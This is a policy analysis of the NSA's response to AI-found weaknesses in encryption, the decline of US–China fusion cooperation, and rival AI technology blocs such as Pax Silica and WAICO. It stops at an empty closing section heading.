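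Glazer was wrong because the lattice papers did not include all the discoveries. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems, and urged a rapid move to the post-quantum standards. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that eight companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the call the same day. The discoveries behind the warning were not those in the lattice papers, and nobody has published them.

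| Finding | Danger to systems in use | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK and shortened AES, July | None | Both attacks |
| Lattices, November | None at the key sizes people use | The four most important papers, after private review |
| Weaknesses found separately by OpenAI and Anthropic | Not immediate, according to the companies | That they exist |

### The request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the companies would halt the work and leave anything further to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei traces the matter back to the summer, when at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the government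 that they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all of them then paused. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work, since the companies look after their own security.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on OpenAI's website. They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had reported them promptly and had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone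 develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, treats the statement as confirmation that the tests are continuing. That doesn't quite contradict The New York Times, because the reported request left room for a small team to continue the work. But the two companies chose to defend the research publicly, quoting an outside authority.

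Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, favours caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research that produces them (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She supports cautious disclosure, and coordination between the laboratories, the security agencies and academic cryptographers, because defenders need time to repair systems. She opposes slowing the research because people trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would mean weaker grounds for trust. She also argues that a pause would not keep adversaries from making a mathematical discovery themselves, since nobody can assume that it will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and Fortune disclosed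 this beside the article.

The trust argument is the stronger of the two. Governments are telling the whole internet to move to lattice-based standards within a few years. Anthropic said its November results slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice behind two of those standards and raised its confidence in another type. A pause in the summer might have delayed that warning until after the move. The cryptographers who reviewed the papers want more openness than either company now offers. They asked laboratories to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt. This would help defenders without revealing how to attack a system.

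The argument about adversaries is stronger if they must find the weaknesses themselves than if they can steal them. Given their lag, Chinese developers might need until some time in 2027 to find the same weaknesses alone. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before, and the infrastructure company Cloudflare has brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. The official American and British target is still the start of 2031. A thief would not have to wait for better models and would have more to steal with each new result. Restricting access reduces the danger of theft without ending the research, if the companies' security is good enough, which officials evidently doubt.

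Announcing the weaknesses also revealed to Chinese laboratories that AI models can find such flaws and that American officials take them seriously. As with the atomic bomb, part of the secret was that it could be done. Allies received a little more detail. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid, so British officials had presumably learned enough to judge it. The NSA could hardly have kept quiet, because people would not hurry to replace their cryptography without being told it was weak.

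New encryption standards protect only messages sent after their adoption. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A method for breaking the old systems would expose those archives even after every website had switched, so the unpublished work at OpenAI and Anthropic will still be worth stealing in the 2030s.

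## What the two sides have shared and withheld in fusion

In 2022, the year the United States began to restrict sales of AI chips to China, American and Chinese physicists were still presenting results from joint fusion experiments. In 2025, the US Energy Department was reportedly discouraging American scientists from attending a fusion conference in China.

### Two tokamaks and one research team

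The joint work centred on two machines, DIII-D in San Diego and EAST in Hefei. DIII-D, which the company General Atomics runs for the Energy Department, has excellent instruments for studying a plasma, but its copper coils heat up, and in 2019 it could hold a plasma for only about 10 seconds. EAST has superconducting coils and by then had held a plasma for 100 seconds. Physicists could develop a way of running a plasma in San Diego and then test in Hefei whether it could be sustained for longer.

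The two governments signed a science agreement in January 1979, and energy officials began formal cooperation on magnetic fusion in 1983. *US–PRC Collaborations in Fusion Energy Sciences* (Lanctot, 2021), by an Energy Department official, lists what the two sides had exchanged since then. Americans helped start up EAST, which shared a control system design with an American machine, so a method that worked on one could soon run on the other. EAST's operators adopted MIT software that predicts disruptions. They also used EFIT, an American program that calculates the shape of the magnetic field inside a plasma, and improved its results with an instrument from the University of California, Los Angeles.

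Equipment also went from China to the United States. The Institute of Plasma Physics in Hefei, which runs EAST, supported the installation of a new antenna that drives current through DIII-D's plasma with radio waves. In EAST's 2019–20 season, American researchers ran its night shift from a control room in San Diego, where it was daytime. During the pandemic, DIII-D's staff used the same procedures to run their own machine with most people off site.

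The main scientific result was a way to run a tokamak without the transformer that normally drives its current. A transformer can do this only for a limited time, and a power plant has to run for months. From 2013 a joint team studied plasmas at such high pressure that they generate much of the current themselves. *Compatibility of internal transport barrier with steady-state operation* reports joint experiments on DIII-D that ran without the transformer and raised a standard measure of fusion performance by at least 30% over earlier work. The team also traced a recurring disturbance to an instability that a nearby wall can calm. Physicists had previously blamed the disturbance on the collapse of the layer that keeps heat in. American researchers then helped to extend this way of running to 60 seconds on EAST.

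Eruptions at a plasma's edge can burn the reactor wall. In 2019 scientists from Hefei and three American institutions published a way to break these eruptions into smaller, more frequent pulses. According to the South China Morning Post's *What trade war?*, a Chinese team planned to repeat the experiment in San Diego the next month.

American work also went into the design of Chinese machines. Scott Hsu, formerly the Energy Department's lead fusion coordinator, told The Wire China that EAST was "largely based on an earlier U.S. design that was never built". He also said that American researchers had provided many of the physics tools that Chinese designers are using for BEST, and that Americans had sat on BEST's board. Lanctot's slides also show American software simulating CFETR, a larger reactor that China was planning. The American government knew about this work and paid for much of it,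 so it would be unfair to call it theft. The exchange looks lopsided now because China has used what both sides learned to design its next public tokamak, while the main new American tokamak belongs to a private company.

### How the joint work wound down

The cooperation faded over several years, and its end is hard to date. In August 2018 the White House tightly restricted transfers of nuclear technology to China, which halted Bill Gates's plan to build a new type of fission reactor in Tianjin. The fusion teams kept working together, and Xu Guosheng, a leader of the Hefei team, said in 2019 that the trade war had not affected them at all. He expected the two countries to remain partners until fusion was ready to sell, which might be decades away, and then to compete.

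The Energy Department paid for the American teams in three-year rounds that began in 2013, 2016 and 2019. In March 2021 Lanctot told a joint workshop that the latest round was in its last year. He said that any new round would follow the priorities that advisers had just set for the department in a plan to prepare the science for an American pilot plant by the 2040s. *Transport and stability in sustained high qmin, high βN discharges on DIII-D*, a conference talk, still described joint experiments in 2022.

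Cooperation was shrinking in other sciences too. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025) reports that American and Chinese scientists wrote about 55,000 papers together in 2017 and about 45,000 in 2022. Over roughly the same years, American papers with European Union partners rose by about a fifth. Joint work between American and Chinese scientists fell most in sensitive areas of engineering, while their work on liver disease and earthquakes grew. The House Select Committee on China has attacked the Energy Department for funding research with Chinese organisations that the committee ties to the military.

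The 1979 agreement outlasted much of this cooperation. The two governments renewed it in December 2024, adding rules on reciprocity and data security. American fusion scientists therefore lost their Chinese partners mainly through decisions about funding and research security, which officials can make without a public debate.

### The empty seats in Chengdu

Nearly 2,000 people from 61 countries attended the International Atomic Energy Agency's fusion conference in Chengdu from 13 to 18 October 2025, according to ITER's *30th FEC in Chengdu* (2025). Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, said no Americans attended. Five people told The Wire China that the Energy Department had discouraged American scientists from going. Researchers had heard in the summer that attending could put their government funding at risk. Three researchers gave The New York Times a similar account, in an article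 that Deccan Herald reprinted. The department did not respond to The Wire China or the Times. The summer warnings came before the federal shutdown that began on 1 October, so the shutdown can't explain them, though it might have kept some government staff at home anyway.

The department also worked with American fusion groups on a competing programme in Washington the same week, which scientists from Japan, South Korea, Britain, Germany and Italy attended. It evidently objected to this host rather than to international meetings. In 1958, by contrast, American scientists went to Geneva to meet their Soviet rivals.

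The boycott can't have protected many secrets, because physicists go to such conferences to present work they intend to publish. But the Americans lost a chance to question Chinese scientists about their new machines. Simon and Wagner make the same argument about science in general, warning that the United States is losing track of the research frontier just as China reaches it.

### What the Hefei declaration commits anyone to

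Five weeks after the conference, on 24 November 2025, the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched an international research programme around BEST, and foreign scientists signed the Hefei Fusion Declaration. The Star's *Amid global fusion energy race, Europe's top nuclear minds are betting on China* (2025) reports that the signatories came from more than a dozen countries, including France, Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Hefei Launches International Program to Advance Burning Plasma Fusion Research* (2025) lists representatives of ITER, the European fusion community and research institutes, but no governments, so The Wire China's description of the declaration as a partnership with 10 countries makes it sound more like a treaty than it is.

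The declaration doesn't commit the signatories to much either. *China launches intl program for fusion energy research* (Zhu, 2025) quotes the declaration's call for "more pragmatic, intimate and transparent international collaboration". The academy's summary adds openness, knowledge sharing and mutual benefit. Neither account mentions money, machine time, a duty to publish or a deadline.

More concrete offers came alongside it. The Hefei institute said it would open its major fusion machines to foreign scientists outside the BEST project, and it reportedly plans a research fund for outsiders. On the same day, EUROfusion (2025), a consortium of European fusion laboratories, released a joint research plan for BEST, which Commercial Fusion puts at nearly 200 pages. Under it, the two sides choose research goals together and each names coordinators, and a separate technology management plan governs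 the collaboration. BEST's designers want a gain above 5 and plan to use the machine to test blanket modules and fuel systems as well as plasmas. European scientists could therefore work on a burning plasma years before ITER produces one in 2039, and the Hefei institute gets their expertise in return.

Scientists outside the United States have mostly welcomed the offer. Gianfranco Federici, who manages EUROfusion's programme, called the declaration "a tangible example of a proposal to overcome differences and conflicts". Alan Costley, a senior British scientist, said China would now play a leading role. Both made their comments at the launch, to a Chinese state newspaper that was unlikely to print doubts. Hsu saw a risk of "U.S. versus the world", but noted that Japan and South Korea had not signed. Andrew Holland, who heads the Fusion Industry Association, an American trade group, thought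 it was too soon to talk about hardening blocs.

China had already opened another tokamak, HL-3 in Chengdu, to foreigners in 2024. More than 80 foreign scientists have since taken part in experiments there, and the programme has produced more than 100 papers, according to the host's own figures, given at a meeting in Vienna this September and reported in World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026). At the same meeting, China Fusion Energy Company, which belongs to the state nuclear corporation, proposed a worldwide programme of joint purchasing and common engineering standards. The corporation said that "cooperation is the only answer", according to Global Times' *China invites global partners to deepen fusion engineering cooperation toward practical applications* (2026).

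The proposal would also help Chinese industry, which could fill many of the joint orders. Standards can win markets too, and the corporation's fusion institute has already written two international ones, for leak testing and for a way of injecting fuel. The institute also told the Vienna meeting that China owns the intellectual property in HL-3's new heating system. Letting foreign visitors use the machine doesn't give them the right to copy it.

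### Lasers and warheads

China has been far more secretive about laser fusion. It did not announce the large laser centre at Mianyang in Sichuan province. An American arms control envoy published a satellite image of the site in November 2020, when it was a cleared plot of land. According to Paddison's *China is building a giant laser*, Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, watched the site for years and eventually saw four long arms around a central hall, much like the layout of the National Ignition Facility in California. Construction documents he shared with Reuters gave the site's name as the Laser Fusion Major Device Laboratory. When Reuters asked about it, China's foreign ministry referred the questions to the "competent authority", according to Doyle's *Satellite images show China building huge secret fusion research facility, analysts say*.

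Mianyang is also home to a nuclear weapons laboratory (Buckley and Chang, *Deep in China's mountains, nuclear revival takes shape in remote facilities*). Laser fusion interests weapons scientists because it briefly creates pressures otherwise found only in stars and nuclear explosions. Comparing the experiments with their computer models helps them judge whether old warheads would still work. The treaty that bans nuclear test explosions, which China and the United States have both signed, allows laser fusion.

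Experts disagree about how much China will gain. William Alberque of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, expects any country with such a facility to improve its existing weapons and find it easier to design new ones without testing them. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, doubts that the difference would be enormous. China has tested 45 nuclear weapons and the United States 1,054, so Chinese scientists have much less data from past tests to combine with the new experiments. Eveleth also finds the investment somewhat reassuring, since a country that invests in laser experiments may not be planning to resume explosive tests.

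The American laser also belongs to a weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, but Livermore announces its record shots, whereas Beijing has said almost nothing about Mianyang. American publicity may have helped the Chinese project. Soon after Livermore announced ignition in December 2022, Zheng Wanguo, a senior scientist at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which does weapons research, urged China to invest in laser fusion. The New York Times concluded that Livermore's success seemed to speed up a plan that was already more than 15 years old. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because builders had cleared the land by 2020 and the end of China's Covid restrictions also sped up construction.

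Military use explains this secrecy better than national habit. The academy has openly announced a second, smaller and more commercial laser facility, in Chengdu. The American lab Livermore was one of the three institutions that worked with Hefei on the plasma eruptions in 2019. Both governments have let some of their scientists cooperate on tokamaks while guarding the laser work relevant to warheads.

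### What Commonwealth publishes, and whether China copies it

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company building SPARC, publishes a good deal. In 2024 its scientists described SPARC's magnets in academic papers. In June 2026 the company published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, its planned power plant (Proctor, 2026, *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*). Such papers give investors and electricity customers a reason to believe in the design and let outside physicists look for mistakes in it. Both benefits matter more to a company that has never made electricity than to one with a product on sale.

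Any account of what Commonwealth keeps secret is partly guesswork. The company has much less reason to publish its manufacturing methods, choice of suppliers or costs than to publish physics papers on how the plasma should behave.

A Chinese competitor has nonetheless caught up with Commonwealth on magnetic field strength. In 2025 Energy Singularity, a start-up in Shanghai, published a paper on a magnet very similar to Commonwealth's. According to Harding in *Fusion's DeepSeek Moment?*, the magnet reached 21.7 teslas, more than Commonwealth's earlier record of 20. But a power plant also needs magnets that are large and reliable.

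Some of this is imitation, but the published papers can't fully explain it. Energy Singularity's founders started the company in 2021 with an approach like Commonwealth's. In two years they designed and built a small tokamak from the same kind of superconductor, and the machine produced its first plasma in 2024. Their engineers were therefore working with this material before Commonwealth published its magnet papers. Dennis Whyte, a Commonwealth co-founder who had good reason to complain of copying, said the Chinese magnet took "really amazing skill" and was not just reverse engineering.

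People also carry knowledge between the two countries. Energy Singularity's chief executive, Yang Zhao, has a doctorate from Stanford, and a London-based engineer told Asia Times that Chinese scientists were returning from the United States to work there. Laban Coblentz, ITER's head of communications, advised Americans worried about Chinese copying to "steal back", meaning they should study how China builds nuclear plants on schedule. Papers and people can still reach Shanghai when Americans are kept away from a conference in Chengdu.

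### Does the side that is catching up share more?

Chinese AI companies tend to publish their models while they are behind, and some of the history of fusion fits this pattern. The Soviet Union opened its research in 1956, when its programme was stuck. China had a minor role in fusion two decades ago and advanced by joining other countries' projects. The United States pulled back from cooperation as Chinese tokamaks caught up with its own.

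China is more secretive about lasers than about any other part of its fusion programme, even though the United States has a clear lead there. This conflicts with the idea that the country that is behind should be eager to share. The timing of China's openness on tokamaks doesn't fit that idea well either. China opened HL-3 in 2024 and invited foreigners to BEST in 2025, after it had become a leading fusion country. When it was weakest, it had few machines that foreigners wanted to use, and most of the knowledge flowed towards it.

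American behaviour doesn't fit well either. Semafor's *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China* (2026) reported such a warning in April, and others in Washington say similar things. If countries became more open when they believed they were behind, these warnings should come with proposals to cooperate, but they usually come with requests for money. The warnings are weak evidence of what Americans believe, though, since fusion executives benefit when Congress is worried. The fall in joint papers across many sciences also suggests that American officials were reacting to China in general, regardless of its position in fusion.

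Ownership of the machine probably explains more than rank does. When a foreign physicist works on BEST, the visitor's methods improve a Chinese experiment, and the visitor takes home knowledge but no hardware. In Grieco's formula, the host's gain, V, is large, and the host can limit the partner's gain, W, by deciding what visitors may see. The United States also shared its own machine, DIII-D, which had 830 users from 26 countries in 2021, but it became less willing to send its people and software to a rival's machine.

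Xu's remark in 2019 suggests that sharing also depends on how close fusion seems to commercial use. He expected the partnership to last until fusion was ready to sell, but it weakened within a few years, as investors began to expect power plants in the 2030s. China's openness could fade for the same reason. If BEST becomes the first tokamak to produce a burning plasma, the Hefei institute will have results that fusion companies want, and it will have to decide whether its European partners may publish them.

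## Blocs: what allies share, what China offers its partners, and where Russia stands

British scientists were among those who signed the Hefei Fusion Declaration in November 2025. Eighteen days later the British government joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to make AI supply chains depend less on China. Britain could do both because the declaration concerned plasma physics and Pax Silica concerned chips and minerals. Washington has since begun telling its partners that they must choose sides in AI.

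### What Pax Silica's members have promised

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Union joined in June 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents this partly as an opening for European business. Taiwan takes part without signing. According to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, the unofficial offices that stand in for embassies in Taipei and Washington issued a joint statement of support instead.

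The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and contains almost no obligations. Its members "encourage" partnerships, "seek" approaches to supply-chain security and "intend" to cooperate more closely. They come closest to promising to share technology when they say they "will endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of advances behind the AI economy. The declaration lists frontier models as an area for partnership but doesn't oblige the United States to release or sell one. In June, 35 countries signed a looser AI Opportunity Statement, which isn't legally binding either.

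Ten of the members went a little further on 15 November 2026. Their San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the technologies they want to protect to include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military advantage or "undue economic leverage". That could cover a Dutch lithography machine, a Korean memory chip or a Japanese chemical. The ten governments proposed five working groups but didn't agree on a common list of controlled products or a binding export regime, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Each government still decides what to restrict. Some participants use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, according to a footnote.

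Little money has visibly followed. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify shipments with cryptographic records and speed trusted cargo through customs. Applications closed in August, and by mid-November the outlet could not confirm that anyone had won. The outlet is small and concedes that its search may have missed an award. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* calls the group the best available vehicle for American aims, but it also finds "few tangible outcomes to date", chiefly the Panama project and a training scheme with Stanford University.

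The allies' firmest commitments are to withhold technology from China, and they predate the Pax Silica Declaration. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands added wider limits on chip-making equipment to their own laws. Companies that break those rules commit an offence, while the Pax Silica Declaration is not legally binding.

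### A catalogue of American AI

The United States is also trying to build a bloc by selling AI abroad. Under an executive order from President Trump, the Commerce Department assembles packages of American AI that cover every layer, from chips and data tools to models, security and applications for particular industries. Consortia of companies propose the packages, and those whose proposals are approved may get help from American officials abroad, access to federal financing and faster review of export licences, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce officials call the result a "menu" for foreign buyers.

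The department received 78 applications by July and approved 33 in November. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies among them, and notes that selection brings government support but not an export contract. A second route opened on 30 November for consortia formed around a single foreign deal.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the programme could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Britain and Japan, for example, already buy American AI. The programme would matter most in countries weighing American systems against Chinese ones, where a buyer can often download the Chinese model for free.

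The sales drive is also in tension with the chip controls. Singapore helped to found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. News of the rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips came within a day. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a report on a Chinese technology site, says the rule extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule is meant to close the route through South-East Asia, but it also means that Singapore, a founding member of the trusted group, now needs permission to buy the group's most important product.

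### The deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea

In September and October 2025 the United States signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with Britain, Japan and South Korea. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) treats the British deal as a model for partnerships that officials would pursue alongside the export programme. All three deals are legally non-binding memoranda.

The British memorandum includes plans for joint use of fusion test facilities and of AI to simulate plasmas. The Japanese memorandum also covers fusion. Both build on fusion partnerships that the Energy Department formed with Britain in 2023 and Japan in 2024. The Korean memorandum focuses on AI, telecommunications, medicines, quantum technology and space, although American researchers have worked for years on Korea's KSTAR tokamak.

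Test facilities are among the easier things for allies to share, because the owner keeps control of the machine. The memoranda don't call for Commonwealth Fusion Systems or its foreign competitors to hand over anything they have paid for.

In December 2025, within days of Britain's signing the Pax Silica Declaration, the press reported that Washington had suspended its technology deal with Britain because it was unhappy with the progress of trade talks. Its complaints included Britain's tax on digital companies and its food-safety rules, which have nothing to do with AI, fusion research or China. The Japanese and Korean deals came alongside trade agreements in which Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $350 billion, in return for lower tariffs than Trump had threatened. Washington was using technology to get better terms from these partners. It was not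 acting on the worry Grieco describes, that a partner might turn a larger gain into military power.

| Arrangement | What kind of commitment it is | What had come of it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Japanese limits on chip-making equipment | National law | In force since 2023, and since 2019 for ASML's best machines |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Statement of intent | 25 signatories by August, few projects |
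| San Francisco Declaration | Statement of intent | Definitions and five proposed working groups |
| Pax Silica Fund | Announced plan for $250 million | No spending on record, according to Bureaucracy Times |
| American AI export programme | Federal help for approved sellers | 33 approved consortia |
| Technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea | Memoranda without legal force | Washington suspended the British one in December 2025 |
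| Commonwealth's order from Fujikura | Commercial order | Fujikura is enlarging its factories |

### Ten thousand kilometres of tape

Commonwealth has ordered more than 10,000 kilometres of superconducting tape from Fujikura, a Japanese cable maker that has developed such tape for over 30 years. The Czech outlet Volný, citing Commonwealth, reports that this is the largest single order ever for tape of its kind. The first deliveries are for Commonwealth's ARC plant in Virginia.

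Commonwealth and Fujikura now depend on each other. Commonwealth has promised electricity to Google and Eni, and ARC's magnets need tape in quantities that few factories can make. Fujikura is adding capacity for a customer whose first machine, SPARC, has not yet run. Fujikura may have idle factories if SPARC performs poorly, and late deliveries of tape would delay ARC. This gives both companies a stronger reason to keep cooperating than the memorandum gives their governments.

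In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for yttrium and gadolinium, the rare earths usually used in the tape. But the tape contains so little of them that Fujikura could store years of supply in one room, even if its factory wasted several times the amount that ends up in the tape. Commercial tape is typically about 4 millimetres wide, with a superconducting layer about two thousandths of a millimetre thick, so 10,000 kilometres of it holds about 0.08 cubic metres of superconductor. That weighs roughly half a tonne, of which at most about 100 kilograms is rare earth. The skill to lay an almost flawless film along kilometres of metal ribbon is scarcer, and Chinese manufacturers are acquiring it too.

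### What China's partners get

On 16 July 2026, 29 governments signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Its members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Asia Times (2026) reports Chinese AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at the Shanghai conference the next day. The two figures probably describe the same group, counted with and without China.

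WAICO members get a voice in setting AI standards, and some get prestige. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph in Shanghai and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general. China has also given grants or loans to projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData, a research laboratory at an American university. That is far more countries than have joined WAICO, so the money is not a reward for membership.

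The same is true of China's best-known offer, its open-weight models. Pax Silica's members can use them too, so Beijing can't offer them as a reward to countries that join. This is the public-goods problem that weakened Snidal's argument for sharing, here affecting the giver. China gains influence and goodwill from its open models, but they give no government a reason to leave the American group.

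That could change. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its strongest models, according to *США требуют от 35 стран выбрать между американским и китайским альянсами* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Beijing could then reserve those models for its friends, but it would lose the contrast with American secrecy that attracts many of them.

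### The price of joining both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in June and the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. As of late October it was the only country to have signed both. It has gained from each side. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, its two main Kazakh-language models use weights that Meta published, and it has agreed with Nvidia and an American developer on a data centre complex worth up to $10 billion. Local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion. Its reliance on American chips also meant that it had to wait for an American export licence before it could start up its first supercomputer.

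In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. It said the department was preparing to exclude countries that also joined the Chinese side. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, calls this a loyalty test. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. By October the department was making the same argument in public. The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) quotes it as saying that countries can't be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in a competing initiative.

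Whether such a threat works depends on how seriously other countries take it. Suppose American membership is worth *a* to a country, adding Chinese membership is worth *b*, and *p* is the chance that Washington would respond by expelling it. Joining both pays when

b > p × a.

If the American side is worth ten times as much as the Chinese one, joining both is still worthwhile as long as the chance of expulsion is below 10%. The inequality leaves out penalties short of expulsion, such as slow export licences, which may worry Kazakhstan more than losing its place in a group without binding rules. It also leaves out Washington's losses, since Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need and expelling it would push those minerals towards China.

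Several governments seem to put *p* quite low. Indonesia has joined WAICO, and Mari Pangestu, a senior economic adviser to its government, says it should be able to belong to both groups. Singapore, which helped found Pax Silica, says it is considering joining WAICO. Others mix suppliers without joining a new group. Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain presented a platform in September built on a Chinese open model, while the kingdom is also buying Nvidia chips. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects even Japan to accept cheap Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

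### Europe's doubts

Europe sells the American bloc some things it can't replace, above all ASML's machines, but buys most of its AI from the bloc. Europe's push for technological sovereignty, the ability to run essential systems without another power's permission, came into conflict with Pax Silica in November 2026. According to Guancha, the *Financial Times* reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration within days of the first ten countries, but that some EU members feared Washington's rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy and regulation.

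They have some recent reasons for doubt. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but many European officials concluded that an American president could interrupt services they relied on. The suspended British deal suggested that Washington might also use technology as leverage in trade disputes. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that Britain and Germany need American goodwill for chips and data centres, and that their access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing."

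Since 2025 the European Commission has been planning "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI in Europe. These would protect European developers if an American cloud company cut them off, but would protect them less against losing access to chips, most of which would come from Nvidia. France's Mistral is the strongest model developer outside the United States and China, and its October 2026 model beat some advanced Chinese ones. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington doubts that anyone outside those two countries can build the very largest models. If he is right, sovereignty for Europe would in practice mean having enough suppliers to survive losing one. Chinese open-weight models would help with that, which is one reason Washington wants its partners to choose between it and China.

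In fusion, Europe is much less dependent. It hosts ITER, runs a large tokamak jointly with Japan, and has a research plan with the institute building BEST. Nobody has yet asked European physicists to choose between working with China and working with the United States.

### Russia between ITER and Hefei

Russia has little to withhold in AI. Tortoise Media's 2024 index of national AI strength ranked it 31st of 83 countries. Sanctions keep it from buying advanced chips openly, and some Russian developers build on Chinese models. T-Bank, for example, based its language models on Alibaba's Qwen. At the end of 2024, President Putin ordered his government and Sberbank, the country's largest bank and a leading AI developer, to work more closely with China. Russia accordingly became a founding member of WAICO, but its membership brings China more diplomatic weight than technology.

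Russia is stronger in fusion. British scientists went to Moscow in 1969 to measure a Soviet tokamak, and Russia still operates several. It also supplies 25 systems to ITER and plans a new machine, TRT, to develop reactor technology. In Rosatom's *Nuclear Fusion* (2026), an April newsletter from the state nuclear company, the head of Russia's ITER office said that cooperation agreements with China's science ministry and its Academy of Sciences were in the final stages of approval. He also said that Russia was interested in joining BEST, a Chinese tokamak.

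Both sides could gain from such an arrangement, since Russia makes good microwave heating equipment and has decades of experience with tokamaks, while China has money and a machine that may produce a burning plasma. But Russia has reasons not to rely on China alone. ITER brings orders to Russian factories and experience to Russian engineers, and it gives Russia a scientific tie to Europe that the war in Ukraine has not cut.

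### What the three presidents settled

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for about 70 minutes, in the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. They agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They also endorsed reform of the United Nations and more production of refined petroleum, and they objected to the International Criminal Court's claims over state officials. The court has a warrant out for Putin, and the United States has imposed sanctions on the court.

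The four points did not include AI, fusion, Ukraine or the war in Iran, although Trump had promised to raise Ukraine. German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral*, by the China specialist Bonnie Glaser, finds no timetable, targets or delegations in the declaration. Glaser thinks the nuclear dialogue matters most and suggests that it could cover the dangers of new technologies. It might then take up AI, for instance its use in warning systems or nuclear command, but nobody has put AI on the agenda. National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges* describes Xi and Putin as much closer to each other than either is to Trump.

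The meeting probably mattered more for the blocs than for the race. Britain, Germany, France, Japan and South Korea were all absent while Trump took a position on the court that many of them reject. In the same week that he was Xi's guest, Washington was asking its partners not to join Chinese initiatives. Rivals can discuss nuclear risk and still compete for partners, but a smaller country accused of siding with both could cite Shenzhen in its defence.

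### How solid the blocs are

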